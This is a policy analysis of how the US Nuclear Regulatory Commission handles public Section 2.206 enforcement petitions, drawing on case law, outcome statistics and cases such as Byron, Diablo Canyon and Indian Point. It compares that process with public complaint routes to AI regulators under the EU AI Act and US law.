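# NRC Section 2.206 enforcement petitions as a model for public triggers of AI regulation

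## What is a Section 2.206 petition, and how does the NRC decide one?

A Section 2.206 petition is a written request that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) take enforcement action against a company it regulates. It is named after 10 CFR 2.206, a section of the federal regulations on nuclear energy. Anyone may file a petition, and the NRC must answer it in writing, though it need not do what the petitioner asks. The procedure is a public trigger, meaning a way for people outside government to make a regulator consider acting. Lawmakers now writing rules for AI companies also have to decide who outside an agency can make it consider acting, and how the agency must respond to them.

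The NRC has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear power and nuclear materials since 1975. Up to five commissioners head it, and a permanent staff under an Executive Director for Operations does the daily work. A company needs a licence to run a reactor. The NRC's main tool for changing, suspending or revoking a licence against the will of its holder, the licensee, is an order under 10 CFR 2.202. An order must state the violation or hazard behind it and the proposed action. The licensee may answer and demand a hearing, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds that public safety requires this or that the violation was wilful. Milder tools include a notice of violation. The NRC says on its public petition page that its own staff start most enforcement actions. There were 71 of the more serious "escalated" actions in 2025, according to *Up & Atom*, a blog on nuclear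 regulation by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

### What the rule requires

Section 2.206, published in the online federal code (eCFR) as *Requests for action under this subpart*, allows "any person" to ask the NRC to open a proceeding under 2.202 against a licence or to take "any other action as may be proper". The petitioner must specify the action and set out the facts that support it. The petition goes to the Executive Director for Operations by hand, post, telegram, e-mail or CD-ROM. Within a reasonable time, the director of the responsible NRC office must either start the proceeding or tell the petitioner in writing why not.

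The regulation lets "any person" file a petition, even without standing, the personal stake that a court would demand. A campaign group in another state therefore has the same right to file as the plant's neighbours. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for a director to answer a petition. It also contains no test for when the director must grant one, which matters a good deal in court.

### From filing to decision

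Management Directive 8.11, *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019), gives NRC staff detailed instructions for handling petitions. This latest revision replaced a version from 2000. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Internal Guidance on Section 2.206 Petition Process* (2019), staff began the revision in 2009, mainly to reduce the burden of responding to petitions, then put it aside until 2016 because of the petitions that followed the Fukushima accident.

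Suppose a woman who lives near a reactor reads the plant's inspection reports and concludes that a backup cooling pump cannot do the job the licence requires. She asks the NRC to order the reactor shut down until the company replaces the pump.

The Executive Director assigns her petition to an office, where a staff member becomes her petition manager. The NRC's *Desktop Guide* (2021), a companion to the directive, gives the manager five business days to screen the petition. Staff can screen out requests made only by telephone, general opposition to nuclear power, letters from mass mailings, claims with no supporting facts, and matters that belong to another agency. They are not supposed to drop a valid safety concern just because the petitioner asked for the wrong remedy. The manager also warns the woman that her petition and name will become public, and sends a copy of the petition to the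 licensee.

The petitioner wants the reactor shut now, so the NRC considers that part of her request first. The Petition Review Board, a panel of NRC managers and staff, considers as soon as possible whether the situation warrants immediate action, and the office director approves or refuses it. The staff must consider immediate action even if a petitioner has not asked for it. A refusal to take immediate action does not end the petition.

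The board then meets, no later than three weeks after the assignment, to decide whether the petition qualifies for review. Its chair, generally a senior executive, makes the decision. The other members include the petition manager, technical staff, someone from the NRC region and someone from the enforcement office, with lawyers and investigators as necessary. All of them work for the NRC, and these meetings are closed to the public. To accept a petition, the board must find that it meets both of these criteria:

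- The petitioner has given facts, beyond a bare assertion, that support the requested action and are sufficient to warrant further inquiry.
- The NRC staff have not reviewed the issue before. If they have, the petitioner must show that the earlier review left the issue unresolved, that its conclusion does not fit her facts, or that she has significant new information which the staff did not consider.

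The second criterion is the hard one for the woman with the inspection reports. NRC inspectors wrote them, so the staff may well have already looked at the pump, and she needs to show what they missed. Outsiders rarely have much plant data beyond what the NRC or the company publishes. The criterion is reasonable, because without it anyone could make the staff repeat finished work. But it favours petitioners with inside knowledge or engineering training.

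The manager next tells her the board's initial view and offers her a public meeting, in person or by telephone or video. Before 2019, petitioners met the board first and heard its assessment afterwards. The new order lets her know which objections to answer, but she must now argue against a view the board has already formed. The NRC invites the licensee to the meeting, and both sides may put questions to the board, but neither has to answer the other. The petitioner has no right to demand the company's documents or to question its engineers under oath, and any response the staff later request from the licensee is voluntary.

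After the meeting, the board makes its final recommendation with the office management's agreement. If it rejects the petition, the chair signs a closure letter giving the reasons. If it accepts, the office director signs an acknowledgment letter and the NRC publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The NRC aims to send one letter or the other within 90 days of the assignment. Brian Holian, then acting director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, sent an acknowledgment letter about the Byron plant in Illinois that gave the petition manager's telephone number and enclosed the notice and a copy of the directive.

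Acceptance starts the technical review. The staff aim to produce a proposed director's decision within 120 days of the acknowledgment letter. They send it to the petitioner and the licensee, who typically have two weeks to comment. The goal for the final decision is 45 days after the comment period ends. A petition that met every goal would take about nine months, but the board can hold a petition in abeyance while it waits for a related staff review, and a supplement from the petitioner can restart the timeline.

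If a petition rests almost entirely on material that the NRC produced or already knows well, and the staff are ready to decide, the director can issue a final decision with the acknowledgment letter, without first giving the petitioner a draft to comment on. The pump petition is an obvious candidate for this because it is built on inspection reports.

The director may grant the petition, deny it, or grant it in part. A full grant can mean an order, which the NRC issues before the decision or with it. The NRC uses "granted in part" when it takes some of the requested actions, and also when it takes different actions that address the underlying problem. If the woman asked for a shutdown and the NRC instead sent the company a notice of violation over the pump, the NRC could record her petition as granted in part even though it had issued no order. This matters when counting successful petitions,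 especially because full grants have been rare.

### Other ways to raise a concern

The NRC's *Enforcement Petition Process* (2019), a brochure for the public, lists several alternatives, and the staff often redirect petitions to them.

A person who wants confidentiality can make a safety allegation. The NRC protects the person's identity as far as it practicably can, which matters most to workers who fear for their jobs. A worker who wants a public, reasoned director's decision, however, has to give up anonymity. An allegation need not request enforcement. The staff also send to the allegation programme any part of a petition that accuses a licensee of wrongdoing, which the NRC defines as a wilful violation, whether deliberate or through careless disregard. If the staff have already reviewed an issue as an allegation, the board will not accept a later petition on it, but the staff will publish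 their earlier conclusion without mentioning the allegation.

A 2.206 petition asks the NRC to act against particular licensees. Someone who thinks a plant complies with the rules but the rules are too weak needs a rulemaking petition, under 10 CFR 2.802. If the woman's complaint were that the NRC's standards for all cooling pumps are out of date, the staff would screen out her petition and could pass it to the rulemaking branch.

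A licensing hearing is the most formal of these routes. When a company applies for a new licence, an amendment or a renewal, a person whom the decision would affect can challenge it before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, whose legal and technical judges are independent of the NRC staff. The challenger must show standing and submit a "contention", a specific dispute about the application. The challenger then becomes a party to the case, with evidence on the record, a ruling from the judges and a right of appeal. A hearing requires an application to contest, whereas a person can file a 2.206 petition at any point in a plant's life. The staff generally will not consider a petition on an issue that is already before a licensing board for the same plant, even if someone else raised it there.

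### Who can overturn a refusal

A petitioner who loses cannot appeal within the agency, because under the regulation the commissioners will not consider requests to review a director's decision. They may review a refusal on their own initiative within 25 days to determine whether the director abused their discretion. The Secretary of the Commission can extend that period. If the commissioners do nothing, the decision becomes final. Petitions that the board closes at the acceptance stage do not get this review, because it applies only to director's decisions. The commissioners could still step in informally under their general power to supervise the staff.

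On a single day, 20 March 1985, the Supreme Court settled most of the law on court challenges to 2.206 refusals. *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* began when Joette Lorion wrote to the NRC in 1981 asking it to suspend the licence of a reactor at Turkey Point, near Miami. The NRC treated her letter as a 2.206 petition and refused it. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that she should have started in a district court, the lowest level of the federal system, because the NRC had held no hearing. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that challenges to 2.206 refusals go directly to the courts of appeals, which already hear challenges to NRC licensing orders. An appeals court reviews the record that the agency compiled and does not need a trial to find the facts, so starting in a district court would only add a layer of review. The justices did not decide in *Lorion* whether courts could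 review a refusal at all.

In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the other case, prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection sued the Food and Drug Administration after it declined their request to act against the use of the drugs, which it had not approved for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, because federal law bars judicial review of decisions it leaves to an agency's discretion. An agency deciding whether to enforce must consider whether a violation has occurred, whether it would win, and whether the case is the best use of limited staff, and judges are badly placed to reassess those factors. The Court added that an agency that refuses to act is not using its coercive power against anyone, and compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to charge.

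A court can still review a refusal if the statute sets guidelines for how the agency must use its enforcement power. The Court also left open the possibility of review when an agency refuses only because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it has adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties. The Court did not rule on refusals that violate the Constitution, because the prisoners had made no such claim.

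Appeals courts have applied *Chaney* to the NRC. In *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), an environmental group had petitioned after the September 11 attacks for stronger protection of the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, including a shutdown. The NRC refused the main requests, citing security work already under way. The Second Circuit dismissed the group's challenge for lack of jurisdiction. It found no standard in the nuclear statutes or regulations for judging the refusal, and no sign that the NRC had abandoned its duties. Section 2.206 never states when a director must act, so it gives a court nothing to enforce. A disappointed petitioner can therefore reach a court of appeals quickly under *Lorion*, but the court will almost always decline to hear the merits because of *Chaney*.

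Licensees have much more recourse than petitioners. A company that receives an order can demand a hearing and take the final result to a court of appeals. It can also contest staff demands inside the agency. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who for years led safety work at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists and filed many petitions himself, cites the Byron plant as an example. In 2015 NRC staff told its owner, Exelon, that Byron and a sister plant did not meet requirements concerning pressure-relief valves and had to be fixed. Exelon appealed to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation and lost. It then appealed to the Executive Director for Operations, who convened a review panel and ruled for the company in September 2016. A 2.206 petition is initially submitted to the Executive Director too, but a petitioner who loses before an office director cannot appeal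 to that official.

Some difference in treatment may be justified, because an order imposes costs and legal duties on a company, while a refusal leaves the petitioner's legal position unchanged. This is similar to the Court's reasoning in *Chaney*. But people near a plant bear the risk if the staff wrongly refuse a petition, and the present rules provide review on request only for staff errors that burden the licensee.

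### The 2026 rule changes

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a wholesale revision of its regulations. The revision does not appear to have affected Section 2.206. The eCFR text as of 13 July 2026 shows no amendment since August 2023, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), current to 1 September, lists no rule whose title refers to enforcement petitions. The NRC is also undergoing what Morgan Lewis describe as its most significant reorganisation since 1987, and a listed rule on organisational changes, due in March 2027, could change which official receives or decides a petition.

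The hearing route has changed far more. In March 2026 the NRC published *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, a proposal to finish most contested hearings within 8 to 14 months. Challengers would have to put more of their evidence into their first filing, and all parties would have lighter duties to hand over documents. After a set date, new contentions would also have to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, so that only critical issues could come in late. In *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the law firm Orrick supports the diagnosis behind the proposal, arguing that the old process sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety.

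The NRC announced its final rule on contested hearings on 30 October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a repost of the announcement, describes three hearing tracks, with most cases to finish in about a year. Hearings used to wait for the staff to complete their technical review, but will now begin as soon as practicable after a judge admits a contention. The rule applies to hearing opportunities that open on or after its effective date, 30 days after publication. The agency described no change to enforcement petitions.

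Challengers will get answers sooner but will have to find experts and assemble evidence earlier, sometimes before the staff have published the analysis that would show where an application is weak. A person who learns of a defect late in the process, or after the NRC has issued the licence, will probably have to rely on a 2.206 petition.

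## How often have petitions succeeded, and why are most refused?

The widest count of petition outcomes comes from the nuclear industry. Ellen Ginsberg, general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, spoke at the NRC commissioners' February 2018 briefing on the petition process. According to Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, the NRC had granted 95 of 412 petitions at least in part since 1975 and denied 266. It had also denied the remaining 51, but the staff took some action that dealt with the problem.

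The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017), published six months earlier, covered 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The NRC had not issued an order in response to any of them.

| What counts as success | Period | Petitions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NRC grants at least part of the request | 1975 to early 2018 | 95 of 412 | 23% |
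| The NRC grants part of the request, or denies it but acts on the problem | 1975 to early 2018 | 146 of 412 | 35% |
| The NRC issues an order | Fiscal years 2013 to 2016 | 0 of 38 | 0% |

These figures are compatible because a petition can succeed on one measure and fail on another. In March 2013 the Alliance for a Green Economy and others asked the NRC to suspend the licences of two reactors, Vermont Yankee and FitzPatrick, arguing that their owner, Entergy, no longer met the financial requirements for running them. They also asked for an investigation of a third plant, Pilgrim. The NRC status report for July to September 2015 records a final decision, about two and a half years after the request, that "partially denied and partially granted" the petition. The petition falls within the four years covered by the Inspector General, during which no petition led to an order. Ginsberg's table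 also combines full and partial grants, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for full grants.

The slides never define the total of 412, so it is unclear whether it includes petitions that the NRC turned away without a director's decision. Ginsberg calls her percentages shares of petitions "filed", which suggests that it does. If so, the rejected petitions must be among the 266 denials, since the table has no other category for them. The volume also suggests that the total includes them, since 412 petitions in 43 years is nine or ten a year, close to the rate of the 38 in four years that the auditors found. But people may have filed more petitions in the early decades.

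Whether rejections are counted could change the success rate a lot. The NRC listed eight petitions as closed in the first and third quarters of 2015, in the report just mentioned and in the NRC's *Quarterly 10 CFR 2.206, "Requests for Action Under this Subpart," Status Report* for January to March. The NRC rejected five of the eight without a director's decision. Of the other three, it partly granted one and denied another, and the report does not give the result of the third. So the NRC granted at least part of one or two petitions, out of three decided and eight closed. If Ginsberg's total leaves out rejections, 35% is too high an estimate of a new petitioner's chances.

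The NRC issued four director's decisions in 2017, according to its *Director's Decisions on Completed Petitions for 2017*. In 2025 it issued two, and denied both petitions completely. One concerned earthquake risk at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and the other accused the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan of misusing money set aside for decommissioning. The NRC's *Quarterly Status Report of Public Petitions* (2026) for July to September 2025 lists a third submission separately, as "screened out", so a count of closed petitions based on the current reports would miss it.

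The NRC's *Quarterly Status Report of Public Petitions* (2026) for the following three months shows no closures and two open petitions, both about the restart of Palisades. Alan Blind, who filed one of them, had by then withdrawn seven of his 13 submissions after the NRC issued some licensing actions. Galvin (2026) told him on 11 August 2026, in *Fourth Status Update on the NRC Staff Evaluation*, that the staff were still evaluating his petitions, 15 months after he filed the first one.

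### Weak petitions and overtaken ones

Some petitions had no chance of succeeding. The submission that the staff screened out in 2025 came from Thomas Saporito, who wanted the NRC to act against distributors of imported frozen shrimp after a warning from the Food and Drug Administration, although the NRC has no authority over food. In 2014 he had asked it to make reactor operators take precautions against Ebola, and the Petition Review Board rejected that too. Saporito had filed five of the 18 petitions in the status report for early 2015, so a single persistent petitioner can noticeably lower the overall success rate. The NRC did accept part of another of his petitions for review, though, about rising cooling-water temperatures at Turkey Point, before denying it.

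Other petitions became moot before the NRC decided them. In June 2012 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the owner of the San Onofre plant in California had broken NRC rules by replacing its steam generators without a licence amendment. In July 2015 the NRC declined to open a proceeding because the plant had permanently shut down. This counts as a refusal, but it is not evidence that the group was wrong about the rules.

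### "Already reviewed"

The NRC's most common reason for rejection in the 2015 reports, given for three of the five rejections, was that it had already looked at the issue. One of the three was Mary Lampert's petition about evacuation estimates for the Pilgrim plant. The NRC took nearly 17 months to reject it, at a time when its goal for acknowledging an accepted petition was 35 days. In the 2025 Palisades decision, the director similarly found that NRC inspection and enforcement had already addressed the alleged misuse of funds.

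Ginsberg made the same point for the industry, telling the commissioners that petitions often duplicate work the staff are already doing. That was true of several petitions filed after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The group Beyond Nuclear asked the NRC to suspend the licence of the North Anna plant in Virginia, which had just been through an earthquake stronger than the plant was designed for. The NRC closed the petition nearly four years later, after concluding that its response to Fukushima had dealt with the remaining concerns.

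A striking example is a petition by seven of the NRC's own engineers about the kind of electrical fault that occurred at the Byron plant on 30 January 2012. An insulator broke, cutting off one of the three phases of the grid supply. One of the two reactors shut down automatically, but its safety equipment stayed connected to the faulty supply, and the uneven current caused some of it to trip off. After about eight minutes, operators disconnected the supply by hand, which allowed the emergency diesel generators to start. A delay of a few more minutes could have damaged the seals on the reactor coolant pumps and caused a leak.

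NRC staff concluded a year later that most US reactors had the same weakness. In October 2013 plant owners committed to a voluntary programme of repairs by the end of 2017, a deadline they later extended to the end of 2018. The staff promised a paper on the issue by March 2015. It had not appeared by February 2016, and the engineers decided to press for faster action, according to Atomic Insights' *What does the "open phase condition" petition mean for US nuclear plants?* They petitioned their employer either to order immediate corrective action at the affected reactors or to shut them down.

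The board refused immediate action because the engineers had presented no significant new information, but it accepted the petition. Holian denied the requested orders in December 2017, after 22 months. By then the commissioners had told the staff to check how well owners were carrying out the voluntary programme, and to consider imposing requirements only where a plant's work fell short. The NRC soon had to revise the decision, which had overstated the number of transformers affected by a similar fault at another plant, but the result stayed the same, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of All Operating Reactor Licensees* (2018).

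The NRC refused this petition because it preferred a voluntary repair programme to an order. The petitioners worked for the NRC, and the agency agreed with them about the defect, so a lack of expertise or evidence cannot explain the refusal.

### Did the petitions change anything?

The engineers may still have got some of what they wanted. *Update on the NRC Seven* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that three months after the engineers filed, NRC staff told an internal committee that they planned to enforce the existing requirements. The staff sent the commissioners a paper on enforcement that month. In November they issued instructions for inspecting the temporary safeguards at plants without permanent repairs, and they finished those inspections by March 2017.

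About a third of the fleet had installed monitoring or protection systems by March 2016, a month after the engineers filed the petition, so the petition can hardly have caused that work. It could have led the staff to finish their paper sooner, but the chronology doesn't show when they would have finished it without the petition.

Ginsberg's figures have the same problem on a larger scale. According to one of her slides, 35% of petitions "lead to new NRC Staff action", but her table shows only that the staff acted on the same subject. She also argued that the NRC often finds these problems by other means. If the staff were already working on a problem, their action is weak evidence that the petition had any effect. The count could also miss petitions that worked. A company might fix a defect as soon as it receives its copy of a petition, and the NRC might then deny the petition because there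 is nothing left to order.

Ginsberg told the commissioners that orders are the wrong measure of effectiveness because they are the NRC's most extreme remedy. She added that the agency should not depend largely on citizens to oversee safety. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who spoke at the same briefing, has said that the NRC never granted a petition from his group, although several helped get problems fixed. They are on opposite sides, but both think that formal outcomes leave out some of what petitions achieve. Each also has an interest in that view, since Ginsberg was defending a process that suits her members and Lochbaum had spent years filing petitions.

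Counting only orders as successes is probably too strict, but orders matter because, unlike voluntary commitments, they are binding. When the engineers asked for an order, the owners had already postponed their own deadline for the electrical repairs by a year.

### When the NRC rejects the evidence

The Diablo Canyon petition, by contrast, failed because the staff studied the petitioners' science and concluded that it was wrong. In March 2024, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Working Group asked for the plant's immediate closure. They argued that its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), had overlooked a large offshore thrust fault, in which one block of rock rides up over another.

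The petitioners based their risk estimate on the January 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, in which the two sides of the fault slipped about 2 metres. They calculated that strain on the supposed Californian fault builds up at 2.0 to 2.8 millimetres a year. At the faster rate, 2 metres of slip would take roughly 715 years to build up. They assumed that every such earthquake would damage a reactor core, so they put the yearly frequency of core damage at 1 in 715, or 1.4 × 10⁻³. PG&E's figure was 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 47 times lower.

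In May 2024, the board initially found that the petition did not qualify because the staff had already reviewed the issue and the petitioners offered nothing significantly new. The petitioners sent more material and met the board in July. In August, the board accepted all four of their concerns for review. So the chance to respond to the board's first assessment can affect whether a petition gets a full review.

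The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* of 26 June 2025 refused a petition about earthquake risk at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The staff found it highly unlikely that a thrust fault exists there with anything like the slip rate the petitioners claimed. No geophysical survey had directly observed one, and field studies showed the local hills rising by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a year. The staff also found the Noto Peninsula a poor comparison, because the plates there push against each other, while those near Diablo Canyon mostly slide past each other. PG&E, the plant's operator, had already considered thrust faults. The petitioners' expert had presented his views at a public workshop in 2012, and PG&E's modellers had built parts of them into one of their alternative models.

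The commissioners declined to review the decision, which became final on 21 July 2025. The petitioners sent further comments ten days later, and in September the staff replied that these contained nothing new. The NRC has since renewed the plant's licences until 2044 and 2045, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC renews Diablo Canyon's license for 20 more years* (2026).

The staff seem to have considered this petition carefully before refusing it. They answered each concern at length and replied separately to five points the petitioners raised about the draft. But they relied heavily on the NRC's own 2016 review of PG&E's model. Although an outside panel had examined that model, nobody outside the NRC judged the dispute between the petitioners and the staff.

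### Staff judging their own work

Petitioners complained to the 2017 auditors that the NRC has a conflict of interest when a petition challenges an earlier decision, because the staff who made the decision also review the petition. Some NRC staff and petitioners pointed out that the process is not meant for appeals. But in practice, the acceptance test for issues the staff have already reviewed makes a petition look a lot like an appeal.

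Auditors from the NRC Office of the Inspector General worked from February to June 2017. They interviewed NRC staff and managers, as well as petitioners who had filed 20 of the 38 petitions, and studied four cases more closely, one from each fiscal year. They checked whether staff followed the agency's guidance and based their decisions on appropriate information, but did not redo the engineering. They found that staff did follow the guidance, but that it was hard to apply. For example, it let staff reject a petition if a "proceeding" was under way but did not clearly define the word. The auditors warned that such vagueness could lead staff to reject good petitions and accept bad ones, but did not estimate how often either had happened.

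The NRC had also promised in 2003 to assess the petition process periodically, but the auditors found no evidence that it had. As a result, managers did not know how much time petitions took in total. Some staff reported spending more than 150 hours on a single petition. Staff also issued two proposed decisions 23 and 56 days late, and first contacted one petitioner 26 days late. The auditors recommended regular assessments and clearer criteria, and NRC management agreed.

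None of this shows that the staff were wrong to refuse any particular petition. The best evidence that they were wrong in a specific case comes from Indian Point, where a company planned to lay a 42-inch gas pipeline across the plant's property. Entergy, the plant's owner, had concluded that a rupture would not seriously threaten the reactors, and an NRC specialist had agreed after running his own calculations. Paul Blanch petitioned in October 2014, arguing that Entergy's analysis was inaccurate and incomplete. He later questioned its assumption that operators in Houston would close the valves within three minutes of a rupture. A pipeline expert he brought to a meeting with the board said the operators might need 20 minutes just to recognise the problem.

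The board at first responded sensibly by asking for a calculation of what would happen if gas escaped for a full hour, but the specialist whose work Blanch was challenging got the job. He reported that the extra time made little difference. In September 2015 the board rejected the petition, saying the NRC had already reviewed and resolved every issue in it.

Blanch's concerns also led to an investigation by the Inspector General, who published the results in February 2020. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines* calls his concerns "relevant and on point" and lists serious faults in the NRC's response:

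- The "one-hour" calculation actually used one minute's worth of gas. The specialist told investigators he considered that more realistic.
- The pipeline company estimated that closing the valves would take at least six minutes after it detected a leak. The NRC had never checked the three-minute figure.
- The NRC told Blanch that it had followed its own guide on explosions "without deviation". It had in fact used an old draft and departed from the final version in a less cautious direction.
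- The NRC told him that a qualified engineer had peer-reviewed the calculations. That engineer thought others at the agency were better qualified, and had looked mainly at Entergy's analysis.

The NRC's chairman, Kristine Svinicki, ordered a review, S&P Global (2020) reported, and acknowledged that the faults were "real", according to RadWaste Monitor. A team of NRC and outside experts, none of whom had worked on the original analysis, then re-examined the question. World Nuclear News' *Indian Point faces no risk from gas pipeline, says NRC* reports that the NRC still held that the plant was safe. Blanch was therefore right that the NRC's analysis was poor, but the board may have reached the right result despite its bad reasons.

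Even so, the petition process failed to catch the errors. Because the board rejected the petition before full review, the commissioners had no director's decision to examine. The Inspector General could expose the faults but not reverse the rejection. The report came more than four years after the rejection, when gas had been flowing through the pipeline for three years.

### The 2021 dispute over reform

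The 2020 expert team also recommended four changes to the petition process. In 2021 some NRC specialists objected, including the agency's petition coordinator and a senior attorney. They made their arguments in the *Differing View*, a statement of dissent attached to the staff's work on the recommendations.

The dissenters thought the NRC had already fixed the process. They said its 2019 revision of the rules had answered both of the 2017 audit's recommendations, and that the staff now assessed the process every three years. The expert team had spent less than two months on the subject, attended no board meetings and never spoken to the people running the new system. The dissenters said two of the team's recommendations described things the staff already did, and a third would only rearrange oversight. They saw some merit in the fourth, which was to add a line to the directive about including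 a range of technical views on each board, but feared the other changes would make the process slower and more rigid, and bring more complaints from petitioners.

Their main argument was that a single case did not justify rewriting the rules. One board had departed from the old procedure by not documenting its analysis in a director's decision, while more than 200 others had followed it.

This is a fair objection to hasty reform, but it depends on Indian Point being an exception. The Inspector General found the errors there by obtaining the specialist's calculations and asking the pipeline company and the makers of the computer program about them. The 2017 auditors looked closely at only four petitions and did not check the engineering in any of them. A board can follow the procedure and still rely on a bad calculation, so the record of the other 200 boards is little help in estimating how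 many did.

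## How can the public prompt an AI regulator to act today?

Members of the public can already complain about AI companies through several routes in the EU and the US, described below. But none of the laws behind these routes requires a regulator to give an ordinary complainant a written answer with reasons, which the NRC must give 2.206 petitioners. These laws also don't create a specific right to challenge a refusal in court.

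| Route | Who may use it | Who receives it | Reply the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU complaint, Article 85 | Anyone | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some products | None set by the AI Act |
| EU complaint, Article 89 | Companies that build products on a general-purpose AI model | The AI Office | A chance to comment before the Commission closes a case that began with the complaint |
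| EU alert, Article 90 | A panel of independent experts | The AI Office | None |
| Incident report, California's SB 53 | Anyone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | None |
| Incident report, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Anyone | A new official in the US Commerce Department | None |
| Complaint to the Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | The Commission's staff | None |

### Complaints about AI products in the EU

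Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, who may complain depends on whether the complaint concerns a general-purpose AI model or an AI system, because the Act sets separate rules for each. A general-purpose model is a trained program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models. A system is a product that runs on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants.

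Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant "market surveillance authority", usually a national body that polices product safety. Complainants need no personal stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so campaign groups can use this route. Under the current text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require the authority to investigate or give reasons, though national law may require more.

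The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

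Suppose a man finds that a chatbot will readily help him write malware. His complaint goes to the AI Office if the chatbot's maker also developed the model, and to a national authority if a start-up built the chatbot on another company's model. In either case, his main objection may be that the model's developer never properly assessed the risk of cyberattacks. The duty to assess that risk falls under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which cover general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* tells people not to use the form for breaches of those articles. Article 85 has no such exception, so a complainant could argue that the Commission reads it too narrowly.

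Even complaints about products have fewer grounds under the Act now than they will later. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers have delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Until then, complaints will mostly have to rely on the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

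A person who complains to the AI Office must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. They receive a reference number, and the office promises to tell them if the complaint is outside its remit. It does not promise to explain a decision not to investigate a valid complaint. The July regulation provides only that the office "may" use its powers after receiving a complaint.

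A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the office a reasoned request for action. The office must reply within four months and either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why not. This is the AI Act's closest equivalent to the NRC's duty to answer petitions, but only another regulator can invoke it. A member of the public could try to persuade a national authority to make the request, though the AI Office would send its reasons to the authority's national contact point rather than to that person.

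### Who can complain about a general-purpose model

The formal right to complain about a model belongs to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on it. Under Article 89, they can tell the AI Office that the model's developer has broken any of its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists these duties, which range from technical documentation and copyright policy to assessing and reducing systemic risks in the most advanced models. A complaint must explain why the company qualifies as a downstream provider and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

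These companies know the models well, but they have reasons to keep quiet. They depend on the developer for their product and must complain under their own name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission treats complaints as confidential, but that the developer can obtain access to the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file. A company would probably complain about missing documentation it needs for its own product before it complained about a risk to the public. An advocacy group might qualify to complain by releasing a small product built on the model, but the AI Office could reject its complaint as ineligible.

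The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives downstream complainants one procedural right. If the Commission opens formal proceedings because of their complaint and then decides there are no grounds for a fine, it must hear their views before closing the case. They have no equivalent right if the Commission never opens proceedings, which is when a complainant would need it most.

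Article 90 gives a separate role to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise on the Act. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk. A majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission then "may" use its powers to assess the matter, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. An alert from independent experts would be hard to ignore politically, but the public has no formal way to request one.

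The AI Office's whistleblower tool also accepts anonymous reports about a model developer from people with a professional connection to it, including employees, contractors and shareholders. Whistleblowers receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the AI Office is the right body to handle the report, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An outsider with evidence about a model can still write to the AI Office, which can open a case on its own initiative, but the letter has no special legal status.

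### What the Commission can do with a complaint

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require the developer to correct problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

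The implementing regulation on model cases lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers did. In an urgent case, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

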